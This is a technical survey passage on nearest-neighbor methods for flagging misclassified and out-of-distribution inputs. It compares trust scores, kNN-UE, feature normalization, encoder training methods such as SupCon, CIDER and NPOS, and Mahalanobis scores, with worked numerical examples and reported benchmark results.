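A prediction can agree with the optimal classifier and still be wrong. Where two classes are equally probable, even the optimal classifier is wrong about half the time. The guarantee of agreement also doesn't help with unfamiliar inputs, because the optimal classifier must choose one of the training classes. A network can therefore agree with it about a photograph that belongs to none of them.

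#### Results on misclassified inputs

Jiang and colleagues found that, on five small datasets of low or medium dimension, the trust score identified a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did. This held for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. The advantage shrank as they trained a network to higher accuracy.

On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, they computed the score from the last layers of convolutional networks and found little or no improvement over softmax confidence. They described the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. Changing the layer or reducing the embeddings to 20 dimensions made little difference. One likely reason is that the network's prediction and the neighbor distances come from nearly the same embedding, so a misclassified image's neighbors often belong to the same wrong class.

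Later comparisons gave mixed results. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) tested the trust score and several other measures on six medical image datasets, and none detected errors better overall than softmax confidence. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, found that the trust score did better on some datasets and worse on others. The table shows some of their results, including those for their own method, NeighborAgg. AUROC here is the probability that a correctly classified input gets a higher score than a misclassified one.

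| Data and classifier | Softmax confidence | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition, logistic regression | 85.3% | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| Letter recognition, neural network | 90.7% | 88.5% | 95.0% |
| Credit card default, neural network | 69.0% | 60.2% | 69.7% |
| MNIST | 90.5% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.7% | 87.0% | 87.5% |

Xiong and colleagues probably used a weaker classifier than Jiang and colleagues, which could explain why the trust score's gain in their CIFAR-10 test seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' result. An uninformative score has an average precision equal to the classifier's accuracy. In Xiong and colleagues' test, a Mahalanobis score only slightly better than chance had an average precision of 83%, which suggests an accuracy of roughly 80%, compared with 93.6% for Jiang and colleagues' network. This difference fits Jiang and colleagues'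 finding that the trust score helps less as classifiers improve.

NeighborAgg replaces the fixed ratio with a small trained model. Its inputs are the similarities between the new example and its K nearest neighbors in each class, plus the classifier's probability for each class. The model learns from held-out labeled data how much weight to give each input. On one dataset of satellite measurements, it gave more weight to the classifier's output for classes where it gave less to the neighbors, with a correlation of −0.90 between the two sets of weights. On all nine combinations of tabular data and classifier that Xiong and colleagues report in detail, NeighborAgg had a higher AUROC than both softmax confidence and the trust score. The trust score beat softmax confidence on only three of the nine.

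These experiments all concern errors on familiar data. Xiong and colleagues treat out-of-distribution detection as a separate task because it assesses the input rather than the classifier's prediction. They suggest that an input is likely to be unfamiliar if it is far from its neighbors in every class, a criterion that depends only on distance.

### Two classes on a line

A one-dimensional example shows which inputs each measure fails to distinguish. Suppose many training examples of class A lie at 0 on a line and many of class B lie at 10. The network predicts whichever class is closer, and k is smaller than the number of examples in either class.

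| New input | r_k | Labels of the nearest neighbors | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | All A | 3 |
| −5 | 5 | All A | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | A and B tied | 1 |
| −1,000 | 1,000 | All A | 1.01 |

The inputs at 2.5 and −5 have the same trust score, since 7.5/2.5 and 15/5 are both 3, but only −5 lies outside the range of the training data. Label agreement doesn't reveal this either, because the neighbors of −5 all have the same label. However, r_k is twice as large at −5 as at 2.5, and a threshold of 3 on r_k flags it.

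The distance also has a limitation: it is 5 for both −5 and 5, although −5 is clearly on class A's side and 5 is exactly between the classes. The trust score and the labels both distinguish these two inputs.

At −1,000, the trust score is almost one because the 10 units between the classes hardly matter at that distance. An input can therefore have a low trust score because it is midway between two classes or because it is very far from both. At moderate distances, such as at −5, the score can be reassuringly high.

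An input whose nearest neighbors all share a label is not necessarily familiar, and their agreement is only weak evidence that it is. A classifier divides the whole embedding space among its classes, including regions with no training data, so the closest examples to a remote input may all belong to one class. Agreement can also be misleading closer to the data. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) measures how often a classifier makes the same decision for an input and its neighbors, and notes that agreement may be high in some regions because the classifier assigns everything there the same wrong class.

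The labels of nearby examples expose some unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) gives an example in which a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 classified an 8 as a 3, although the 8's embedding was closer to examples of 2. The trust score of that prediction would therefore be below one. If the embedding had been closest to examples of 3, the neighbors' labels would have matched the wrong prediction, and only the distance to those neighbors could have revealed a problem.

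### Scores that combine distance and labels

A score can use both kinds of information by measuring r_k only among training examples of the predicted class. The distance is then large if the input is far from all of the training examples or if its close neighbors belong to other classes. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* tests this variant on images that have been rotated or otherwise transformed. The method tries many transformations of each image and keeps the one that is most familiar according to the score. On a set of rotated objects, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 60.7% with the predicted-class distance and to 48.3% with the energy score. The paper also compares about twenty scores on four other datasets, and the trust score was not the best on any of them. Ordinary kNN distance was best for handwritten digits, and the predicted-class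 version was best for handwritten letters and digits together.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) defines a score that uses the k-th neighbor distance within each class and subtracts the average of the other distances from the smallest. In the line example, the score is 2.5 − 7.5 = −5 for the input at 2.5 and 5 − 15 = −10 for the input at −5. But an input at 0, in the middle of class A, also scores 0 − 10 = −10, so no threshold can separate the remote input at −5 from a typical member of the class. The problem is less severe when an unfamiliar input is about equally far from all classes, because its score is then close to zero.

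#### Adding a label term to a distance term

Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, add the two kinds of evidence together. Their method, kNN-UE, multiplies all of the classifier's logits by a weight

W = a · (average of exp(−d/τ) over the neighbors) + λ · (share of neighbors with the predicted label + b),

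where d is a neighbor's distance and a, τ, λ and b are constants fitted on held-out data. A smaller positive weight moves the class probabilities closer to equal without changing which class is highest.

The following table uses the constants a = 0.5, τ = 1, λ = 0.5 and b = 0.1 from an illustration in their paper. The last column assumes two classes whose logits differ by 4 before weighting.

| Neighbors | W | Probability of the predicted class |
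|---|---|---|
| At distance 0, all agree | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| At distance 5, all agree | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| At distance 0, none agree | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| At distance 5, none agree | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Distant neighbors whose labels agree with the prediction and close neighbors whose labels disagree with it lower the probability by the same amount. This is reasonable if the goal is only to decide how much to trust a prediction. But the probability no longer shows whether the input is unfamiliar or its neighbors' labels contradict the prediction.

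Hashimoto and colleagues also ran the method without its label term. They trained a sentiment classifier on IMDb film reviews and tested whether its adjusted confidence could distinguish film reviews from Yelp restaurant reviews. AUROC was 63.2% for ordinary softmax confidence, 70.4% with the distance term alone, and 71.1% with both terms. The extra 0.7 points are smaller than the variation between training runs, so nearly all of the improvement came from distance. The restaurant reviews are unfamiliar only in topic. The labels "positive" and "negative" still apply to them, so they would count as familiar under the label-based definition common in image benchmarks.

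The label term had a clearer effect on wrong predictions. When the classifier misjudged a restaurant review, adding the label term lowered its average confidence from 0.82 to 0.72. For correct predictions, average confidence fell only from 0.95 to 0.93.

Labels did not always help. When the classifier had to find names of people, places and organizations in text, adding the label term made its confidence worse at ranking correct predictions above incorrect ones, on familiar text and on both kinds of unfamiliar text. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the large number of classes, or their imbalance, may be responsible.

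Mukhoti and colleagues keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart by reporting density and softmax entropy as separate numbers. A nearest-neighbor method can do something similar with little extra computation, because one search returns both the neighbors' distances and their indices in the training set, which can be used to look up their labels. Ambiguity between the training classes is meaningful only for familiar inputs, so a user can first compare r_k with its threshold and then use the labels to assess the prediction only if the input passes.

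## Why features are normalized and how encoder training matters

Neighbor distances depend on where each input sits in the embedding space, so they are strongly affected by whether the embeddings are normalized before the search and how the encoder is trained. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, skipping normalization made the kNN detector useless on ImageNet, and a different training method cut its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by more than half.

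### How length affects distance

Let u be the embedding of a new input, v a stored embedding, and θ the angle between them. The squared Euclidean distance is

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v,

where ‖u‖ is the length of u, called its feature norm, and the inner product u·v equals ‖u‖‖v‖ cos θ. Rearranging gives

‖u − v‖² = (‖u‖ − ‖v‖)² + 2‖u‖‖v‖(1 − cos θ).

The squared Euclidean distance between embeddings a and b, separated by an angle θ, is (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)² + 2‖a‖‖b‖(1 − cos θ). The first term depends only on the difference in length. The second grows with the angle and with both lengths, so the same angle produces a larger distance between long embeddings than between short ones. Normalization sets both lengths to one, so the first term disappears and the squared distance becomes 2 − 2 cos θ.

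Suppose a familiar input has a norm of 30 and lies 20 degrees from a stored embedding with a norm of 24. An unfamiliar input has a norm of 8 and lies 60 degrees from a stored embedding with a norm of 12. The raw distances are

- familiar: √(30² + 24² − 2 × 30 × 24 × cos 20°) ≈ 11.1
- unfamiliar: √(8² + 12² − 2 × 8 × 12 × cos 60°) ≈ 10.6

Before normalization, the unfamiliar input appears slightly closer to the training data than the familiar one, although its feature vector points in a very different direction from its neighbor's. After normalization, the familiar input's distance is 0.35 and the unfamiliar input's is 1.0, so any threshold between them flags only the unfamiliar input.

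Raw distances can fail to flag inputs with very short embeddings. An embedding of length zero lies at distance ‖v‖ from every stored embedding v, so its r_k is the k-th smallest norm in the memory bank. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, note that black or single-color images often activate a network only weakly and so produce short embeddings. A nearly blank image can therefore pass as familiar if the bank contains enough short embeddings.

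### The ImageNet ablation

Sun and colleagues tested the detector with and without normalization on a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, trained on ImageNet with supervised contrastive training (SupCon, explained below). Normalization lowered the average FPR95 by 61.05 points to 38.47%, so the detector using raw distances must have accepted about 99.5% of unfamiliar images. A detector with random scores would accept 95%. Raw distances did worse than chance because unfamiliar images tended to be closer to the training data than familiar ones.

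Their explanation, mentioned earlier, is that familiar images have longer embeddings, which inflates the distances between them. They found this pattern in this network, and earlier studies had reported it in others. The pattern matches the example above and could also explain why Bahri and colleagues' unnormalized detector did worse than chance on house numbers.

However, the ablation covers only one network. The 61-point gain is evidence that raw distances can fail completely, but they may fail less badly with other encoders.

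### Do familiar inputs always have longer embeddings?

Müller and Hein dispute that familiar inputs have longer embeddings in all models. They say researchers saw this pattern mostly in simple networks trained for an unusually long time. They became interested in embedding length while trying to explain why the Mahalanobis distance works well on some networks and poorly on others, which the next section covers.

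The most closely studied network was SwinV2-B, a transformer-based image classifier. Many unfamiliar images had embeddings with small norms in this network, but norms also varied widely among familiar images, both between and within classes. The norms varied much less in another transformer, which its developers had trained with a carefully chosen mix of data augmentation and regularization.

This changes the explanation for normalization more than the advice to use it. If some familiar classes have much longer embeddings than others, raw distances make their members look unfamiliar, even if familiar and unfamiliar images have the same average norm. Normalization removes that error too. If all norms are nearly equal, normalization only rescales the distances, which makes little difference. It should hurt mainly when unfamiliar inputs have unusually long embeddings, because length would then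 help identify them.

### What the norm could have added

Discarding the norm also loses information. Suppose a network has three classes and a final layer without bias terms, so its logits are proportional to the length of the embedding. An embedding with logits of 10, 0 and 0 gives the top class a probability of 0.9999. An embedding in the same direction but a tenth as long has logits of 1, 0 and 0, and a top probability of 0.58. After normalization the two embeddings are identical, so they have the same r_k even though their maximum softmax probabilities differ.

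If unfamiliar inputs do tend to have short embeddings, the norm is useful evidence by itself. It is a problem only because Euclidean distance combines it unhelpfully with the angle. Müller and Hein describe several methods that train a network on normalized features and then use the norm from before normalization as the score.

#### Dividing the distance by the activations

*Catalyst* divides the neighbor distance by a factor γ. In the simplest version, γ is the sum of the embedding's values, each capped at a threshold. If no value is negative, as in many convolutional networks, γ roughly measures the embedding's length. For the same neighbor distance, a shorter embedding therefore gets a higher score, which marks the input as more unfamiliar.

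With a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this lowered average FPR95 from 64.05% to 31.11%. The improvement was greatest on plants and animals from iNaturalist, where FPR95 fell from 78.61% to 27.54%, and smallest on Textures, where it fell from 16.29% to 10.53%. On scenes from Places365, however, the same version slightly raised FPR95 for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The meaning of the ImageNet result depends on whether the baseline distance used normalized embeddings. If it did not, the improvement could come largely from dividing by the norm, which is itself a form of normalization. In the earlier example, dividing each raw distance by the input's own norm gives 0.37 for the familiar input and 1.32 for the unfamiliar one, which corrects their order. If the baseline was already normalized, dividing by the norm gives 0.012 and 0.125, so the unfamiliar score is about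 eleven times the familiar one instead of three times. The improvement would then mean that the norm adds information that the angle lacks.

#### Did the recent baselines skip normalization?

*Catalyst* defines kNN without normalization, which suggests that its baseline uses raw features. Its account of the experiment doesn't mention normalization either, but it uses the distance to the 50th neighbor instead of a mean and says this follows the standard protocol, which does normalize features. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, also describes the kNN score as a Euclidean distance to stored features, without mentioning normalization.

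The baseline results in *Catalyst* look more like those of a normalized detector. The baseline's FPR95 of 64.05% is much closer to the 54.68% that Sun and colleagues got with normalized embeddings than to the 99.5% implied by the ablation. Sun and colleagues used a comparable ResNet-50 and images from the same four collections, but with k = 1,000. On CIFAR-10, the two papers' averages for a ResNet-18 are 31.02% and 29.15%, though the datasets differ slightly. But the ablation used a contrastively trained network, and raw distances may fail less badly in an ordinary one. The baselines were probably normalized, but the published descriptions and results do not prove it.

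The AUROCs that *Catalyst* reports for kNN on ImageNet don't help, because some of them are impossible. For example, its table lists an AUROC of 99.43% with an FPR95 of 16.29%, but AUROC can't exceed 99.19% at that FPR95. The detector rejects 5% of familiar images and accepts 16.29% of unfamiliar ones, and every rejected image scores as less familiar than every accepted one. At least 0.81% of the pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images are therefore in the wrong order.

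#### Partial normalization

Another option is to remove only part of the norm's influence. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* divides each embedding h by ‖h‖^α, where α is between zero (no change) and one (full normalization). The following table shows the result for the two inputs from the earlier example.

| Exponent α | Familiar distance | Unfamiliar distance |
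|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| 0.2 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.0 |

Even an exponent of 0.2 puts the two inputs in the right order, while keeping some information about length.

The paper developed partial normalization for a score based on how sharply the energy score curves as the embedding changes. It also tested partial normalization on several existing scores computed from the logits, but not on kNN. The best exponent for the curvature score was close to 1 on CIFAR and about 0.2 on ImageNet. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, the curvature score's AUROC was 87.81% without normalization, 88.65% with partial normalization and 62.23% with full normalization. Full normalization also reduced the ordinary energy score's AUROC from 87.51% to 64.92%.

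This is not a reason for kNN detectors to avoid full normalization on ImageNet. Full normalization shrinks the logits along with the embedding, and can make them so small that the network gives every class almost the same probability, whatever the input. Neighbor distances don't have this problem, because the stored embeddings shrink too. In the same paper's comparison on ImageNet-200, the kNN detector had an AUROC of 88.52%, about the same as the partly normalized curvature score. A smaller exponent might still improve it, but that needs a separate test.

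### Centering before normalizing

Some implementations subtract the average training embedding from every embedding before normalizing. This shifts every point by the same amount, so it preserves raw distances but changes the angles between embeddings. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, 3) are 11 degrees apart. If the average is (10, 2), they become (0, −1) and (0, 1), which point in opposite directions. Centering could therefore help when all embeddings share a large common component that hides smaller differences.

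Subtracting the average before normalizing can also exaggerate trivial differences. If the average is (10, 2), the nearly identical vectors (10.1, 2) and (9.9, 2) become (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), which normalization places on opposite sides of the unit circle. The effect is strongest for inputs close to the average.

Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), in *Open Horizons*, centered and normalized embeddings before computing kNN scores, but did not report results without centering. They treated six CIFAR-10 classes as familiar and the other four as unfamiliar, and used pretrained encoders without further training. The mean distance to five neighbors had an AUROC of 52.6% with a ResNet-50 and 50.9% with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. With CLIP, an encoder trained to match images to their captions, the AUROC was 88.0%.

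Centering alone probably did not cause the two poor results. The energy score, which did not use the centered features, reached only 64.6% with the same ResNet-50, so that encoder made the unfamiliar classes hard to separate even without centering. Feature preparation and k were the same for all three encoders, yet changing the encoder raised the kNN detector's AUROC by more than 35 points.

### Cross-entropy and supervised contrastive training

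Most classifiers learn by minimizing cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. This pushes the correct class's logit up relative to the others, but it doesn't directly require two images of trucks to have similar embeddings, as long as the final layer can identify both as trucks.

Supervised contrastive training compares embeddings with one another instead. For an image i in a training batch, the loss is

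L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_p log [exp(z_i·z_p/τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i·z_a/τ)].

Here z is a normalized output vector, P(i) is the set of other images in the batch with the same label as i, p runs over that set, and a runs over all images in the batch except i. The temperature τ, which Sun and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the closest images count. The loss falls when vectors from the same class point in similar directions and vectors from different classes point in different ones. Since the vectors have length one, training acts on the angles between them, and the neighbor distance between normalized vectors also depends on those angles.

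Sun and colleagues compared the two kinds of training using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table shows the FPR95 of the kNN detector.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Cross-entropy | SupCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 27.97% | 2.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 18.50% | 1.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | iSUN (scenes) | 24.68% | 20.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 26.74% | 8.09% |
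| CIFAR-10 | Places365 (scenes) | 47.84% | 23.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | Reported average | 29.15% | 11.07% |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 59.77% | 30.18% |
| ImageNet | SUN (scenes) | 68.88% | 48.99% |
| ImageNet | Places (scenes) | 78.15% | 59.15% |
| ImageNet | Textures | 10.90% | 15.55% |
| ImageNet | Reported average | 54.68% | 38.47% |

SupCon did better on eight of the nine datasets. The exception was Textures with the ImageNet network, where it accepted about five points more of the unfamiliar images. (The four ImageNet figures for cross-entropy actually average 54.43%, slightly less than the paper reports.)

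The comparison between the cross-entropy and SupCon networks does not isolate the effect of the loss. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues trained the cross-entropy network for 100 passes through the data and the SupCon network for 500, with a different learning-rate schedule. The SupCon networks also classified more accurately, with 95.07% accuracy versus 94.21% on CIFAR-10 and 79.10% versus 75.08% on ImageNet. Some of the improvement may come from longer training or a better classifier.

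Higher accuracy is unlikely to explain all of SupCon's advantage. Müller and Hein tested the kNN detector on 44 publicly available ImageNet networks, using five unfamiliar datasets. FPR95 was 67.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 47.0% for a SupCon ResNet-50, even though the SupCon network was less accurate (78.7% against 80.9%). These networks came from different training runs with different settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

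### Other differences between encoders

Embeddings can suit a kNN detector without contrastive training. Sun and colleagues also tested a vision transformer whose final training on ImageNet used cross-entropy. Its FPR95 averaged 38.0% over the same four datasets, about the same as the SupCon ResNet-50. The transformer did better on iNaturalist, where it accepted 7.30% of images compared with 30.18% for the SupCon network, but worse on textures, where it accepted 39.91% compared with 15.55%.

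Among the 44 networks of Müller and Hein, FPR95 for the kNN detector ranged from 25.8% to 77.8%. The most accurate network had the best result, but a more accurate classifier did not always make a better detector. For example, two versions of a large vision transformer shared an architecture and a collection of pretraining images. The original had 81.5% accuracy and an FPR95 of 34.0%. The version trained with heavier augmentation and regularization had 85.8% accuracy but a worse FPR95, accepting 50.6% of unfamiliar images.

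Architecture affects detection even when accuracy hardly changes. In *Catalyst*, two convolutional networks, a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-101, both classified CIFAR-10 with about 94% accuracy, but the baseline kNN detector had an FPR95 of 31.02% with the ResNet and 13.08% with the DenseNet. Hassan and colleagues changed only a ResNet-18's activation function, the simple formula applied to each unit's output. This made little difference to the kNN detector on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 its FPR95 was 67.0% with the usual function (ReLU), 62.1% with another, and almost 84% with two others.

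Every kNN result therefore depends on the encoder used. The 18-point improvement from SupCon on CIFAR-10 is about as large as the difference between these two convolutional architectures.

### Which features to store

#### The penultimate layer or the projection head

SupCon networks add a projection head, which turns the penultimate embedding into a shorter vector for the contrastive loss. In the ImageNet network of Sun and colleagues, the penultimate embedding has 2,048 numbers and the head's output has 128. The kNN detector had a lower FPR95 on all four unfamiliar datasets when it used the penultimate embedding instead of the head's output, even though the training directly adjusts the angles of the head's output.

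Sun and colleagues suggest that the longer vector keeps more information. This is plausible, because the loss doesn't penalize the head for discarding details that don't help distinguish the training classes, and an unfamiliar object may differ from familiar ones only in those details. But the comparison changed both the layer and the number of dimensions, so it can't show which matters more.

#### Clipping large activations

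Sun and colleagues also tried clipping, which replaces any activation above a threshold with the threshold itself. They had introduced this technique the year before as ReAct, after observing that unfamiliar images sometimes produce extreme values in a few units. Combining it with the kNN detector on the SupCon ImageNet network lowered average FPR95 from 38.47% to 26.45% and raised AUROC from 90.91% to 93.76%.

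Normalization alone does not remove the effect of extreme values, because a few large numbers can determine an embedding's direction. Suppose a stored embedding is (10, 3, 0) and an unfamiliar input's is (10, 0, 3). Their normalized distance is only 0.41 because they share the large value of 10. If clipping caps every value at 3 before normalization, the embeddings become (3, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 3), and their distance rises to 1.0. The distance from the stored embedding to a familiar input at (10, 2, 0) rises only from 0.09 to 0.20.

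Clipping too low would erase real differences, so the threshold needs tuning. *Catalyst* clips activations when it computes γ and sets the threshold at a percentile of the values on familiar data. It chooses the percentile by adding random noise to familiar images and treating the results as unfamiliar. This avoids collecting real unfamiliar inputs, but the best threshold for noisy images may not be the best for an unknown species of bird.

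#### Averages and spread

In many image networks, each number in the penultimate embedding is an average over all positions in the image. A pattern that appears strongly in one corner can therefore give the same number as one that appears weakly everywhere. Hassan and colleagues add a multiple of the standard deviation across positions to each average. For Swin-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet, this lowered the FPR95 of kNN from 69.14% to 37.17% over five datasets. Replacing each average with the maximum lowered it only to 66.67%.

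Adding the standard deviation changes both the direction and the length of an embedding. The paper doesn't state whether the features were normalized, so the improvement might come from either change.

### Encoders built for nearest-neighbor detection

SupCon was designed for classification and happens to suit kNN detectors. CIDER and NPOS, two training methods published in 2023, aim at detection directly.

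CIDER gives each class c a prototype μ_c, a unit vector that follows the average direction of the class's embeddings during training. Its loss has two parts. The compactness part, for an embedding z of class c, is

−log [exp(z·μ_c/τ) / Σ_j exp(z·μ_j/τ)],

which falls as z moves toward its own prototype and away from the others. The dispersion part, for C classes, is

(1/C) Σ_i log [(1/(C − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(μ_i·μ_j/τ)],

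which is large when different prototypes point in similar directions. Minimizing both gives tight classes that are spread widely over the sphere. As Müller and Hein note, CIDER then uses kNN to detect unfamiliar inputs.

NPOS adds artificial outliers and uses neighbor distances to create them.

1. Compute r_k for recent training embeddings and select those with the largest values, which lie at the edges of the familiar data.
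2. Generate new points by adding random noise to the selected embeddings.
3. Keep the new points that lie farthest from the training embeddings, and treat them as unfamiliar.
4. Train the encoder to separate these points from the familiar embeddings, while also keeping each class together.

The artificial outliers in NPOS are points in embedding space rather than images, so it doesn't need a collection of unfamiliar images. But it can prepare the encoder only for unfamiliar inputs whose embeddings are near those points.

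Zhang and colleagues compared CIDER and NPOS with the ordinary kNN detector in OpenOOD v1.5, and neither was consistently better than kNN. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, AUROC on far-OOD datasets was about 95% for CIDER, 94% for NPOS and 93% for kNN on a cross-entropy network. On near-OOD datasets, all three were between 90% and 91%. With CIFAR-100, AUROC on near-OOD datasets was about 80% for ordinary kNN, 78% for NPOS and 73% for CIDER.

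The specialized training helped slightly with images plainly different from the training data but not with similar ones, and with 100 classes CIDER was clearly worse than standard training. These results also suggest caution about the much larger SupCon gains, which Sun and colleagues measured mostly on what would now count as far-OOD data.

### Do tighter classes help?

Sun and colleagues conclude that a "compact and normalized feature space" is the key to the kNN detector's success. They tested normalization directly with an ablation, but their evidence for compactness is weaker because they did not vary it on its own. They show a two-dimensional picture in which the SupCon classes look tighter and better separated, and report that the SupCon network detects more unfamiliar images.

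*Don't Collapse Your Features* used a different detector to compare ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, which adds a penalty on the distance between each embedding and the center of its class. The paper reports that CenterLoss raised the ratio of between-class to within-class distance from 2.5 to 7.5. Accuracy rose slightly, from 93.11% to 93.40%, but average AUROC fell from 94.83% to 93.66%. AUROC was lower on all three unfamiliar datasets: house numbers, unrelated CIFAR-100 classes and random noise.

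The difference could be due to chance, since the comparison used only one random seed for each version. In the paper's five runs of the CenterLoss version with different seeds, average AUROC ranged from 92.09% to 94.48%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. The 1.17-point gap between the versions is not much larger than that standard deviation, and the best CenterLoss run nearly matched the only run without CenterLoss.

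The detector was also a small network rather than kNN. It combined the Mahalanobis distance with two other measures, and its training data included examples of house numbers. One of the paper's explanations, that tight classes make the covariance matrix unreliable, doesn't apply to a kNN detector, which has no covariance matrix. The other, that CenterLoss squeezes the space between classes, fits poorly with the paper's own measurement, in which the classes became more separated relative to their width.

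Still, tighter classes might not help, because kNN detection depends on how much larger r_k is for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. Suppose r_k is typically 0.3 for familiar trucks and 0.6 for the unfamiliar pickups of the earlier example. If training reduces the first to 0.1 and leaves the second at 0.6, detection becomes easier. But if the encoder makes trucks more alike by ignoring the details that set pickups apart, pickups also move closer to the other trucks. If the distances become 0.1 and 0.15, the class is three times tighter but the pickups are harder to detect.

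SupCon and CenterLoss can have opposite effects. SupCon pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, and the detector reads its embeddings one step before the layer where the loss applies. CenterLoss only pulls each class together and leaves cross-entropy to separate the classes. However, pushing the training classes apart does not specifically help with pickups, and CIDER, which both pulls and pushes, performed worse on near-OOD images with CIFAR-100.

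## Nearest neighbors compared with Gaussian models of the features

The Mahalanobis score is the closest alternative to the kNN detector. It uses the same embeddings but measures distance to the class means instead of to individual training examples. Sun and colleagues found that kNN did better in every average they reported, but Müller and Hein found that a Mahalanobis score with normalized features did better than kNN on all 44 ImageNet networks they tested. Normalization explains part of this disagreement and differences between networks explain more of it, but one gap remains unexplained.

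### The Mahalanobis score

The score needs labeled training data, because it starts from the classes.

1. For each class c, average the training embeddings to get the class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from each training embedding h_i the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix from all N differences together: S = (1/N) Σ_i (h_i − μ_{y_i})(h_i − μ_{y_i})ᵀ, where y_i is the class of example i.
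3. For a new input with embedding h, compute the squared distance to each class, d_c² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c).
4. Take the smallest of these distances as the score, and flag the input if it exceeds a threshold.

Lee and colleagues originally computed the score at several layers, but most later work uses only the penultimate one.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ divides the squared difference in each principal direction by the variance of the training data in that direction. The data vary independently along these directions. A difference of 2 adds 1 to the score in a direction with variance 4, and 400 in a direction with variance 0.01.

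The formula comes from a probability model with two assumptions:

- The embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian distribution.
- All classes have the same covariance matrix.

Under these assumptions, the log density of class c at h is a constant minus d_c²/2, and the constant is the same for every class because the classes share a covariance. The class with the smallest distance therefore has the highest density at h, and thresholding that distance is equivalent to thresholding that density.

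Either assumption can fail. Suppose that in one direction the trucks form two groups, front views near −5 and side views near 5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The class mean is 0 and the variance is about 25. An input at 0 gets a distance of zero, the lowest possible, while the trucks score about 1. The input is therefore scored as more familiar than the trucks, although no truck is near it. A kNN detector flags the input because it has no close neighbors.

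Suppose two equally large classes have variances of 1 and 9, so the shared variance is 5. An input 3 units from either mean scores 9/5 = 1.8, even though that distance is three standard deviations for the first class and only one for the second.

### What rescaling adds

The kNN detector avoids both errors because it makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. But it weights a difference of a given size equally in every direction, even if the training data hardly vary in some of them.

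This matters most when an embedding has many directions. Suppose a class has variance 1 in each of 20 directions and variance 0.01 in a 21st. An unfamiliar input looks like a typical member of the class except in the 21st direction, where it is 1 unit, or ten standard deviations, from the mean.

| | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared Euclidean distance to a stored example | 40.0 | 41.0 |
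| Average squared Mahalanobis distance to the class mean | 21 | 120 |

The squared Mahalanobis distance rises almost sixfold, but the squared Euclidean distance rises by only 2.5%, far less than it varies among familiar inputs. Choosing the nearest stored examples lowers both Euclidean figures but doesn't remove the problem, because every stored example is about 1 unit away in the last direction.

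Which method works better depends on whether unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data in directions where those data vary little, and on how badly the Gaussian model fits the features.

### The 2022 case for nearest neighbors

Sun and colleagues argued that the Gaussian model fits badly. They applied the Henze–Zirkler test, which checks whether data with many dimensions are Gaussian, and it rejected normality for the embeddings of each class at the 5% level. This shows that the embeddings of each class are not Gaussian, but not that the mismatch makes detection worse. With thousands of examples per class, the test can reject a distribution that is close enough to Gaussian for detection.

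Their comparisons on the same networks are more direct evidence. The table shows average FPR95. For the SupCon networks, the Gaussian method is SSD+, which combines supervised contrastive training with a Mahalanobis score.

| Familiar data and network | Training | kNN | Gaussian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Cross-entropy | 29.15% | 37.94% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SupCon | 11.07% | 16.52% |
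| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 54.68% | 87.43% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SupCon | 38.47% | 63.24% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | Cross-entropy | 38.02% | 63.18% |

For the CIFAR-10 model trained with cross-entropy, the Mahalanobis score did better than kNN on three of the five unfamiliar datasets. It accepted 9.24% of house numbers, against 27.97% for kNN, and 6.02% of iSUN scenes, against 24.68%, and it was narrowly better on Textures. Its average was worse because it accepted 67.73% of LSUN scenes and 83.50% of Places365 scenes, where kNN accepted 18.50% and 47.84%.

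On ImageNet with the cross-entropy ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 97% or more on three of the four datasets, worse than the 95% expected from random scores. Its AUROC on the two scene datasets was about 42%, so it tended to rank scenes as more familiar than ImageNet's own test images. Imprecision in the density estimate alone should push the results toward chance, not below it. Raw neighbor distances also did worse than chance on ImageNet, and normalization fixed this.

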